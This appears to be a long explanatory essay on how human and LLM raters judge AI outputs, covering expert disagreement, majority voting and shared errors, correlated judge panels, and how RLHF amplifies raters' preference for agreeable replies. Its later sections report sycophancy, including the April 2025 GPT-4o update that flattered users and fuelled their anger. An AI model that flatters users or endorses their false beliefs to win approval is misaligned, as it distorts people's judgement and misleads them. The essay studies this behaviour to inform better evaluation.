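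Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated the replies too and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of 50. That puts two raters against one, but Afrasyab designed the test and so isn't an ideal tiebreaker. The test was also crude in places. Of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, and seven were for rewriting or administrative tasks, where clinical uncertainty is irrelevant. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab thought clinical information was really missing, the judges' average approval rate was 29 points above that of the human majority, up from 21 points on all 50.

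LLM judges aren't always more lenient than experts, however. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that LLM judges broadly followed human experts' ratings of mental health replies but gave higher scores. But in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, the most common disagreement was that GPT-4o rated a response as having a high potential for harm where a clinician rated it as best practice. This accounted for about 20% of the 232 disagreements. An evaluator therefore has to compare each LLM judge with experts on the task in question, rather than subtract a few points from every judge's scores to correct for leniency.

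### Trained writers and general readers

Expert and lay raters reach opposite verdicts most clearly when judging prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were prompted to do the same. In a second round, versions of GPT-4o trained on the books of 30 of these authors replaced those models. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

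The paper gives some results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 works out as the AI text winning about 27% of comparisons, because the ratio in this analysis is the square of the odds of winning. In percentages, the AI text won this often:

| AI text | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From a prompt | Better written? | 27% | 57% |
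| From a prompt | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author's books | Better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author's books | Closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

For prompted text, a judge validated on the general readers would tend to favour the AI passages, and one validated on the writers would tend to reject them. Pooling the votes would give the general readers far more weight, because 19 of them and only three writers rated each of these pairs. Even if the writers were unanimous, they could overturn the general readers' choice only when the general readers had split 10 to 9.

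The general readers hardly agreed with one another on the quality of prompted text, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the writers. As a group they leaned towards AI text, but one reader's choice barely predicted another's. Varied tastes would produce the same low kappa, so it does not show that the readers were incompetent. The writers may have agreed partly because their programmes taught them similar tastes. They had also written the human passages, although nobody rated their own.

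Some evidence suggests the writers noticed things that the general readers missed or didn't mind. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through an AI detector and found that writers marked down prompted text with high detection scores, partly because of its clichés, while general readers didn't. Spotting clichés is a skill, but how much they should count against a passage is a matter of taste. When the AI was trained on an author's books, the writers preferred its text too, so the choice of raters mattered most for the weaker AI text.

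### When experts disagree

Replacing lay raters with experts assumes that experts agree well enough to provide a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight factors. Their reliability, the share of variation in scores that came from the replies rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where it matters most. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent but different approach to care, which led them to rate the same reply differently. More training in the rating scheme might therefore not have made them agree.

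More time doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts judge AI answers to 413 questions about management decisions in Europe, with two experts per question. Rating the six answers to one question took about five hours. Even so, when the two experts ranked the answers by preference, they put only about 67% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to about 72% when Arnal and colleagues ranked the answers by how many items they met on a checklist written by the question's author. The checklist seems to have helped a little by turning part of a broad judgement into smaller questions that raters can answer by reading.

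Experts also disagree with their own earlier scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. When some of them rescored proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 25% were one point lower and 37.5% were one point higher. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

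Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small LLM imitate each expert. Its scores matched the experts' exactly about 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. They conclude that experts are easier to imitate on questions that can be answered from the proposal itself than on questions that require outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was among the easiest to imitate, with 34% exact matches, yet surely depends on facts outside the proposal. More surprisingly, giving the LLM an expert's own written criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts. Perhaps experts can't fully describe how they judge, though a larger model might have made better use of the descriptions.

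Some disagreement depends on the question raters are asked rather than on who the raters are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rating emotional support agreed closely on how much a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) but far less on how much it endorsed the user (kappa 0.40).

### Facts, standards and tastes

How to handle expert disagreement depends on the item. If two pharmacists disagree about whether a dose is safe for a particular patient, at least one of them is wrong, and they should look it up, since replacing them with lay raters won't help. Two novelists can disagree about a paragraph without either being wrong, so the evaluator must decide whose taste the label should represent. The psychiatrists' disagreement falls in between. Whether a reply makes self-harm more likely is a question of fact, though a hard one, but how much risk to accept for a more open conversation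 is partly a question of values. Averaging their scores would hide both the missing evidence and the choice of values.

Small expert panels are a problem for factual items too, but evidence can often fix it. A single mathematician who finds an invalid step in a proof can show it to everyone else. Questions of standards or taste may have no such step to point to, so the choice of experts can determine the result. Afrasyab's two outside clinicians would have led to different conclusions about most of the judges. Creative writing graduates can't represent the reading public, however good they are and whether the panel has three or 300.

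Experts may also want something different from what users want or need. This is a strong objection to using expert labels for style, but not for factual items. A publisher who wants to know which book will sell should ask people who buy books, even if trained writers would dislike their choices.

In the empathy study, the people who had shared their problems also rated how the replies had made them feel, for six of the sub-components. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the crowd and the people seeking support inflated their ratings out of politeness, and they may well be right. But on these questions the raters were predicting how a reply would make a particular person feel, and that person's own answer, even if polite, is the closest available thing to ground truth. The experts may still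 know better which replies help people in the long run, but testing that would require a follow-up with the people who sought support, not another panel of raters.

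## When a vote removes mistakes and when it strengthens them

A vote can correct a rater's mistake only if enough of the other raters avoid it, which depends on why raters go wrong. When one rater misreads a question and another clicks the wrong button on a different item, the rest of the panel can outvote both. But if all the raters learned the same false fact at school, the majority will endorse it.

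### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and their errors must be independent, meaning that learning one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. If both conditions hold and the voters are equally accurate, a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

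Three raters are enough to see why. Call rater accuracy p. All three are right with probability p × p × p. Exactly two are right with probability p × p × (1 − p), and this can happen in three ways, depending on who makes the mistake. So

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 + 0.441). With five such raters the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. If 100,000 people each had a 51% chance of being right, their majority would be wrong about once in eight billion votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, find that unbelievable and blame the assumption of independence.

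When each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose a misleading item leaves each rater with only a 40% chance of getting it right. Three raters then reach the right majority 35.2% of the time, and eleven only about 24.7% of the time. An evaluator who doubts the three-rater label and pays for eight more ratings therefore makes the label more likely to be wrong.

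### A mix of ordinary and misleading items

A rater who is right 70% of the time is rarely right 70% of the time on every item. Suppose 80% of the items in a test are ordinary, with rater accuracy at 0.8, and 20% are misleading, with rater accuracy at 0.3. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, as before, but the votes turn out differently:

| Raters per item | Every item at 0.7 | Ordinary items (0.8) | Misleading items (0.3) | The mixed test |
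| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 98.8% | 7.8% | 80.6% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80.0% |

In the mixed test, accuracy peaks at 80.7% with 13 raters, then falls towards 80% as more are added. With 13 raters, the vote already gets nearly all the ordinary items right, so adding more mostly reduces the number of misleading items it gets right by chance.

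The raters in this example never influence each other, yet their errors across the test aren't independent. A rater is wrong on 30% of items overall. But if one rater is wrong about an item, that item is more likely to be misleading, so the chance that a second rater is also wrong about it rises to 43%. This is shared error, in which many raters make the same mistake on the same item for the same reason.

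Large panels can do worse than one person. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half the questions are easy, with each voter 99% likely to be right, and half are hard, with each voter 49% likely to be right. One voter is right 74% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right only about half the time, because it is almost always wrong on the hard questions.

They also prove a more modest theorem for voters who face a mix of questions. Bigger groups still do better, provided that voter accuracy is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount. But as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. The mixed test above doesn't meet the condition, since a fifth of its items have an accuracy of 0.3 and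 none has 0.7, which is why group accuracy on it peaks and then falls.

High agreement among raters doesn't show that their majority labels are correct. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time on every item agree with each other on 58% of items. In the mixed test they agree on 66%, even though the panel's majority labels are worse. On a single item, a 70/30 split looks the same whether the 70% are right or wrong. If 95% of raters share a misconception, two raters agree about it 90.5% of the time, and the item looks like one of the easiest in the test.

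Helping raters with the misleading items can raise the panel's accuracy in a way that adding votes can't. If a better explanation raised raters' accuracy on those items from 0.3 to just 0.55, a panel of eleven would be right on 91.7% of the mixed test instead of 80.6%. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point about democracies. Under the classical theorem, a large enough crowd is almost certain to be right, which makes education look almost unnecessary.

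### Where shared errors come from

Raters who work alone may still not be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to each other. The advisers still read the same bank balance sheets and rely on the same theories, so if these mislead one adviser, they will probably mislead most of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* adds the example of distractions such as noise and heat, which have nothing to do with the question but can impair everyone's judgement at once.

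When people rate AI answers, a majority vote strengthens the mistakes that most of them share. Common misconceptions are the simplest case. Many people believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and an answer that repeats this will sound right to most of a lay panel. Reference material can also mislead raters who would otherwise have disagreed with each other. A mistake in one of WMT's reference translations, for example, could have misled every crowdworker who relied on it instead of the Chinese original.

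Instructions can have the same effect. Adding participants to Hartmann's study of "they" would probably not have corrected the common mistake about "everyone", because the new participants would have read the same instructions.

Quality checks can make the raters more alike. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with an LLM's help, recruited native English speakers in the US and UK who had attended college and had high approval ratings on Prolific. It also screened them with four test questions chosen from items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. If those earlier raters had agreed on a wrong answer, the test would penalise people who got it right. Test questions are safer when the answer comes from evidence rather than from an earlier vote. The published examples look harmless. In one, a speaker talks about encouraging her children to vaccinate their own kids,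 and the right label is "Family & Friends".

Working conditions are a more speculative source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods under stress, or reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They propose an audit for this effect but have not measured it. Public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it isn't clear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot replies.

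Their arithmetic is useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose raters make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting reply. Overall support for that reply rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. With a large panel, it changes the majority label only on close items, such as one where support for the comforting reply would rise from 48% among unstressed raters to 51% overall. On those items, a bigger panel would make the wrong label more certain.

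Shared conditions can also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of n, and ratings within a group have correlation r, then

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, this gives an effective sample size of about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. They also distinguish this problem from the 3-point shift. Correlation makes the average less precise, but a shift in one direction would remain even if the raters were independent.

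Raters' votes become dependent in an especially direct way when they consult the same AI. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, but two of them copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time, the same as with three independent raters, instead of the 83.7% expected from five. If three of the five copy the chatbot, the majority label is always the chatbot's answer.

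A good chatbot might well know more than the raters, so copying its verdicts could improve the labels. But the labels would then be a poor test of an LLM judge built on the same model, because the test would partly compare the model with itself. It is also hard to tell how often raters copy, because a verdict is only a click and has no writing style to show where it came from. Raters may also share a bias toward agreeable answers, even if none of them use a chatbot.

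### Weighting raters by their reliability

A simple majority vote gives careless and careful raters equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. It can begin with the majority labels, which it uses to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then works out new labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

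In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). If one rater has an accuracy of 0.9 and two others have 0.6, their weights are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best rater's answer wins even when both of the others disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a simple majority. Dawid–Skene weighting can also correct for raters who are too strict or too lenient, and make use of answers from a rater who misread the scale and always gives the opposite answer.

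Weighting raters by how often they match the majority doesn't correct shared errors, because it also assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another for any given right answer. If three of five raters apply the same mistaken rule and get the same 20 of 100 items wrong, the majority is wrong on those items even if the other two raters get everything right. The three mistaken raters then agree with the majority on 100% of items and the two accurate ones on 80%, so the method gives more weight to the raters who share the mistake.

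Real crowds are often much better than this. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) used 39 sets of human ratings to compare each method's confidence in its labels with how often the labels were right. For a simple majority, they measured confidence as the share of raters who voted for the label, and on average this was lower than the labels' actual accuracy. Condorcet's theorem explains how that can happen. If eleven independent raters are each right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a 7 to 4 majority is right about 93% of the time, though only 64% of the raters voted for it. So there is decent evidence that voting usually removes mistakes.

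Dawid–Skene weighting tended to be overconfident. This could be because it counts raters' shared errors as separate pieces of evidence, or because there were too few ratings to estimate each person's reliability. Still, on 800 pairs of texts with ten human ratings each, its confidence was off by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for the simple majority.

### Panels of LLM judges

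Replacing people with a panel of LLMs doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. LLMs don't get tired, and an evaluator can choose them from competing companies, but they learn from much of the same text and usually all get the same prompt.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this matters with nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Applied to the panel as a single group, the formula for effective raters gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

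The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%) and well below the roughly 94% expected if the models had made their errors independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. Even their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and keeping only the best model from each company didn't help either. The three most similar pairs were all made up of models from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

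Some of these errors may not be real, because Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as correct. Half of the mistakes on the items that every model got wrong came from answering "contradiction" when the human majority didn't. The models may share a stricter standard for what counts as a contradiction, though rewording the prompt hardly changed the result. Kohli also estimates that ten human raters are equivalent to four to six independent votes, but the comparison is biased in people's favor because a mistake that most of them share is counted as the right answer.

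A fourth test avoids this problem by using RewardBench, a set of paired answers with fixed correct choices. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member, and was still worth only about two votes. Dawid–Skene weighting made no difference on RewardBench and lowered accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 70.7%.

A method that models the correlation between judges' votes can sometimes use it, so Kohli's conclusion that better ways of combining the votes can't overcome the correlation seems too strong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adapts a model from physics in which neighbouring magnets influence each other. The adapted model has a number for each judge's tendency to vote yes, and a number for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote yes together. The method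 estimates these numbers from the votes, without the correct labels.

Their first example has three judges, and the first and third usually vote alike. On one item, the second and third vote yes and the first votes no. A method that uses each judge's error rates but assumes their errors are independent gives "yes" a 96.8% chance of being right. Accounting for the dependence lowers that chance to 3.8%. The example is rather contrived, because the first and third judges vote yes more often when the right answer is no than when it is yes, and this pattern of votes would occur on only about one item in 400.

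Their more general result is harder to dismiss because it applies even when every judge is better than chance. Suppose that about 70% of a large panel votes "bad" when a summary is bad. When a summary is good, nearly all the judges usually vote "good", but on one good summary in five, nearly all of them vote "bad". A majority vote will get those summaries wrong however many judges join the panel. A method that accounts for this pattern can get them right, because a near-unanimous "bad" vote is a sign that the summary is good.

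Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten LLM judges on three tasks. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. Each method was right this often:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Modelling dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
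| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

Reliability weights helped greatly with the summaries and hardly at all with toxicity, while modelling dependence helped with all three. The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the "correct" label is itself the vote of at least five people, so the method may have become better at predicting a human majority rather than at recognising toxicity. The summaries are a stronger test because the incorrect ones contained deliberately added factual errors.

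The results only partly support using one model per company as a way to avoid dependence. On toxicity, models from the same company were clearly more alike than models from different companies. On relevance the difference was small, and on summaries the two DeepSeek models were slightly less alike than the average pair from different companies.

When the judges' shared error runs in a known direction, changing the number of votes needed for a verdict can help. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 LLMs to check AI-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The models typically recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four models called invalid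 raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. This rule still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed the experts' labels to choose four as the threshold.

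## Raters who reward agreement and polish

Researchers have studied raters' preference for replies that agree with the user far more than the other mistakes raters can share. If most raters have this preference, adding votes won't remove it, and a judge or reward model trained to match them will learn it too. The strength of this preference depends partly on what counts as agreement and on who is rating.

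A reply can validate a user's feelings without agreeing with their claims. Suppose a user complains that a friend humiliated them at dinner for saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "which it is". Agreeing with the claim would be a factual error, but the reply can sympathise about the dinner and still say that the capital is Canberra.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as suggestions in place of instructions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's assumptions. This may be because both replies to a request usually accepted them, since models did so about 90% of the time on another set of advice questions in the paper. For 99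 of the requests, the preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, rather than from people.

The rater may be the user, clicking a thumbs-up on a reply to their own message, or a third party reading someone else's conversation. A third party has no pride at stake, but the rating instructions can reduce this difference. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue* (2025), people rated conversations they had just had, and three outsiders who rated the same conversations were told to judge as if they were the users.

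### How a slight preference grows

The first widely cited evidence came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose between pairs of replies for Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of a reply predicted that raters would prefer it. With other features held equal, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. They were also more likely to prefer truthful replies, and the paper described the data as only "somewhat" encouraging agreement with the user's views.

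A mild preference can still produce a strongly sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and pairs in which one reply agrees with it and the other corrects it. They measure the raters' bias as

bias = average of log(P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correcting reply wins))

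If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, a bias toward agreement makes it score agreeing replies higher on average. If the fit is imperfect, the same happens when the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. This can happen even if raters don't favour one side of a debate. They may reward sceptical replies to a climate sceptic and alarmed replies to an activist, and the reward model can learn from both to score agreement higher.

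Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The bias is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so the agreeing reply gets a score 0.2 points higher. Training then makes high-scoring replies more common, while a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from where it started. In the idealised version of this process, if every agreeing reply has the same 0.2-point lead,

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × 0.2)

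where β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard the training pushes for a higher score. The table shows how often the trained model would agree with the false belief, for one model that began by agreeing 30% of the time and another that began at 1%:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Model that began at 30% | Model that began at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 7.0% |
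| 20 | 96% | 36% |

The raters are close to indifferent throughout. The model becomes sycophantic because training favors whichever replies score higher instead of copying the raters' 55/45 split, and each increase in pressure multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply again. Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident of the right answer produces almost no agreeing replies for training to amplify. The second column of results supports this for moderate pressure, but the protection disappears if the pressure is high enough.

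The bias depends on how strongly raters prefer a reply as well as on which reply wins. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in each of nine pairs, but 95% prefer an especially clear correction in a tenth. The log-odds in favour of agreement average about −0.11 across the ten pairs, so the learned reward favours correction overall, even though agreement won nine of the ten votes. Majority labels discard the strength of each preference and record only nine wins for agreement and one for correction.

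Majority labels can also exaggerate a weak preference. If five independent raters each choose the reply that agrees with the user with probability 0.55, that reply wins the majority about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a reward gap of 0.38 points instead of 0.2.

Under heavy pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose corrections all score 0 and most agreeing replies score −0.5, but one agreeing reply in twenty is charming enough to score 2. A model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 29% of the time at a pressure of 1, but about 90% of the time at a pressure of 3. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect sycophancy to fall.

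Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they added a user's wrong belief. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and picking from more replies increased it further. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made the model more truthful. The replies were generated under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ in quality from those a model would give without such instructions.

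The paper gives two explanations for why raters would prefer agreement. A rater may find the agreeing reply kinder without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the correction is wrong. Users who rate replies to their own messages are especially likely to hold the belief, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using their ratings produces more sycophantic models than hiring separate raters. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested much the same in a comment quoted by Lambert (2025) in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Schulman also called the choice between the two arrangements understudied, and the conjecture remains untested.

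### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable involved users rating their own conversations. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

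OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

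The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks did not test for. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns. It later called this "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

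This is limited evidence about raters, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal did. Lambert argues that the signal was probably too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. But he also asks whether the new version might have been a better assistant for most purposes and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the test users could have been right about their own conversations, and the average would have hidden the cases that mattered.

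### Experiments with users

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of agreement from the effects of other changes that come with a new model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either supported or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

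Participants rated the supportive replies higher for quality in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined disputes and 0.46 for the real ones, an increase of roughly 9 to 15%. In the experiments that measured willingness to return, participants who got a supportive reply were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They also trusted the AI more.

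The replies affected people's judgement too. After discussing their own conflict with the supportive chatbot, participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Some described the supportive chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so they evidently didn't think they were rewarding flattery.

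In the imagined disputes, Reddit users with nothing at stake had condemned the person's behaviour, but participants who imagined being that person gave higher marks to an AI that excused it. An evaluator who wants raters to notice bad advice might therefore do better to ask outsiders, without telling them to imagine being the user. The comparison isn't exact, since the Reddit users judged the behaviour and not the AI's reply.

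The experiment about real conflicts is harder to interpret as evidence of bias, because nobody established who was in the right, and some participants probably deserved support. In all three experiments, the replies either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done, and there was no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval.

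The results also did not clearly support the idea that people are more biased when rating replies about themselves. The quality gap was smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. But the imagined conflicts involved a single reply, while the real ones involved a whole conversation, so the difference may have nothing to do with whose conflict it was.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with a separate measure of accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Another asked for mild sycophancy, a third demanded strong sycophancy, and the last added no personality at all. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test (53–54%). When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, however, their accuracy separated sharply. Naveed and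 Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three political questions with one of the versions, and asked them to rate it out of five:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No added personality | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
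| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants found the most accurate version the least respectful and the least satisfying, and they trusted it less than the version with no added personality. But they rated the strongly sycophantic version, which gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, no better than the ordinary model. The ordinary model already matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral, so the appeal of agreement seems to level off.

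The participants discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and the moderation of social media, where there was no factual error to catch. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions, which the participants never saw, so the study does not show that people preferred inaccurate answers. The researchers also point out that their instructions changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, even though it was instructed to be polite.

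In a second study, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. An LLM marked the quality of their final drafts, and the scores did not differ significantly between versions. The difference in approval therefore didn't come with a measurable difference in usefulness, at least for short emails that most people can write anyway.

Users may also be poor judges of what they have learned. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example. When the examples came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chose them, only 5.9% did, yet that group's confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot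 was instructed to confirm their guesses.

Even a perfectly rational person with no vanity would become more certain of the guess "numbers that go up by two" if the chatbot replied with 8, 10 and 12 and they thought the example was independent of their guess. A version instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever did somewhat better than the ordinary chatbot, at 11.8%. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise. If a participant had gained confidence without finding the rule, their thumbs-up would have been sincere but useless as a label.

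### Warmth, length and confidence

Polish is harder to assess than agreement because it can be a real merit. Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately in one of the imagined-dispute experiments. The 804 participants read replies written in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The content of the replies significantly affected quality ratings, but tone had no significant overall effect. This suggests that making a critical reply friendlier might not close much of the gap in approval.

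Training a model to be warm may also make it agree with users more, even if raters reward only warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compared original models with versions trained to be warmer, asking each model the same questions with and without a user's wrong belief attached. Questions that a model got wrong both times cancelled out, so the difference measured only the errors caused by the user's belief. Developers who reward a kind manner can therefore end up with a model that makes more factual errors, even if no rater preferred an incorrect answer.

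Length and formatting affect votes too. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, reported that longer answers tended to win, and that headings, lists and bold text had smaller effects. They began publishing rankings that adjust for style. This adjustment can overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by containing something the shorter one left out. It would be better evidence of a mistake if raters preferred an answer that had been padded without adding information. The repeated lists in the MT-Bench paper tested this, but the raters were LLMs.

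There is more direct evidence that a confident tone leads raters into error. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that crowdworkers noticed fewer of the factual mistakes in answers written assertively. This seems at odds with the finding in *Social Sycophancy* that people preferred indirect language. Perhaps people want certainty about facts and tact about their private lives, in which case their preference for a confident or cautious style would depend on the subject.

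### Three preference datasets compared

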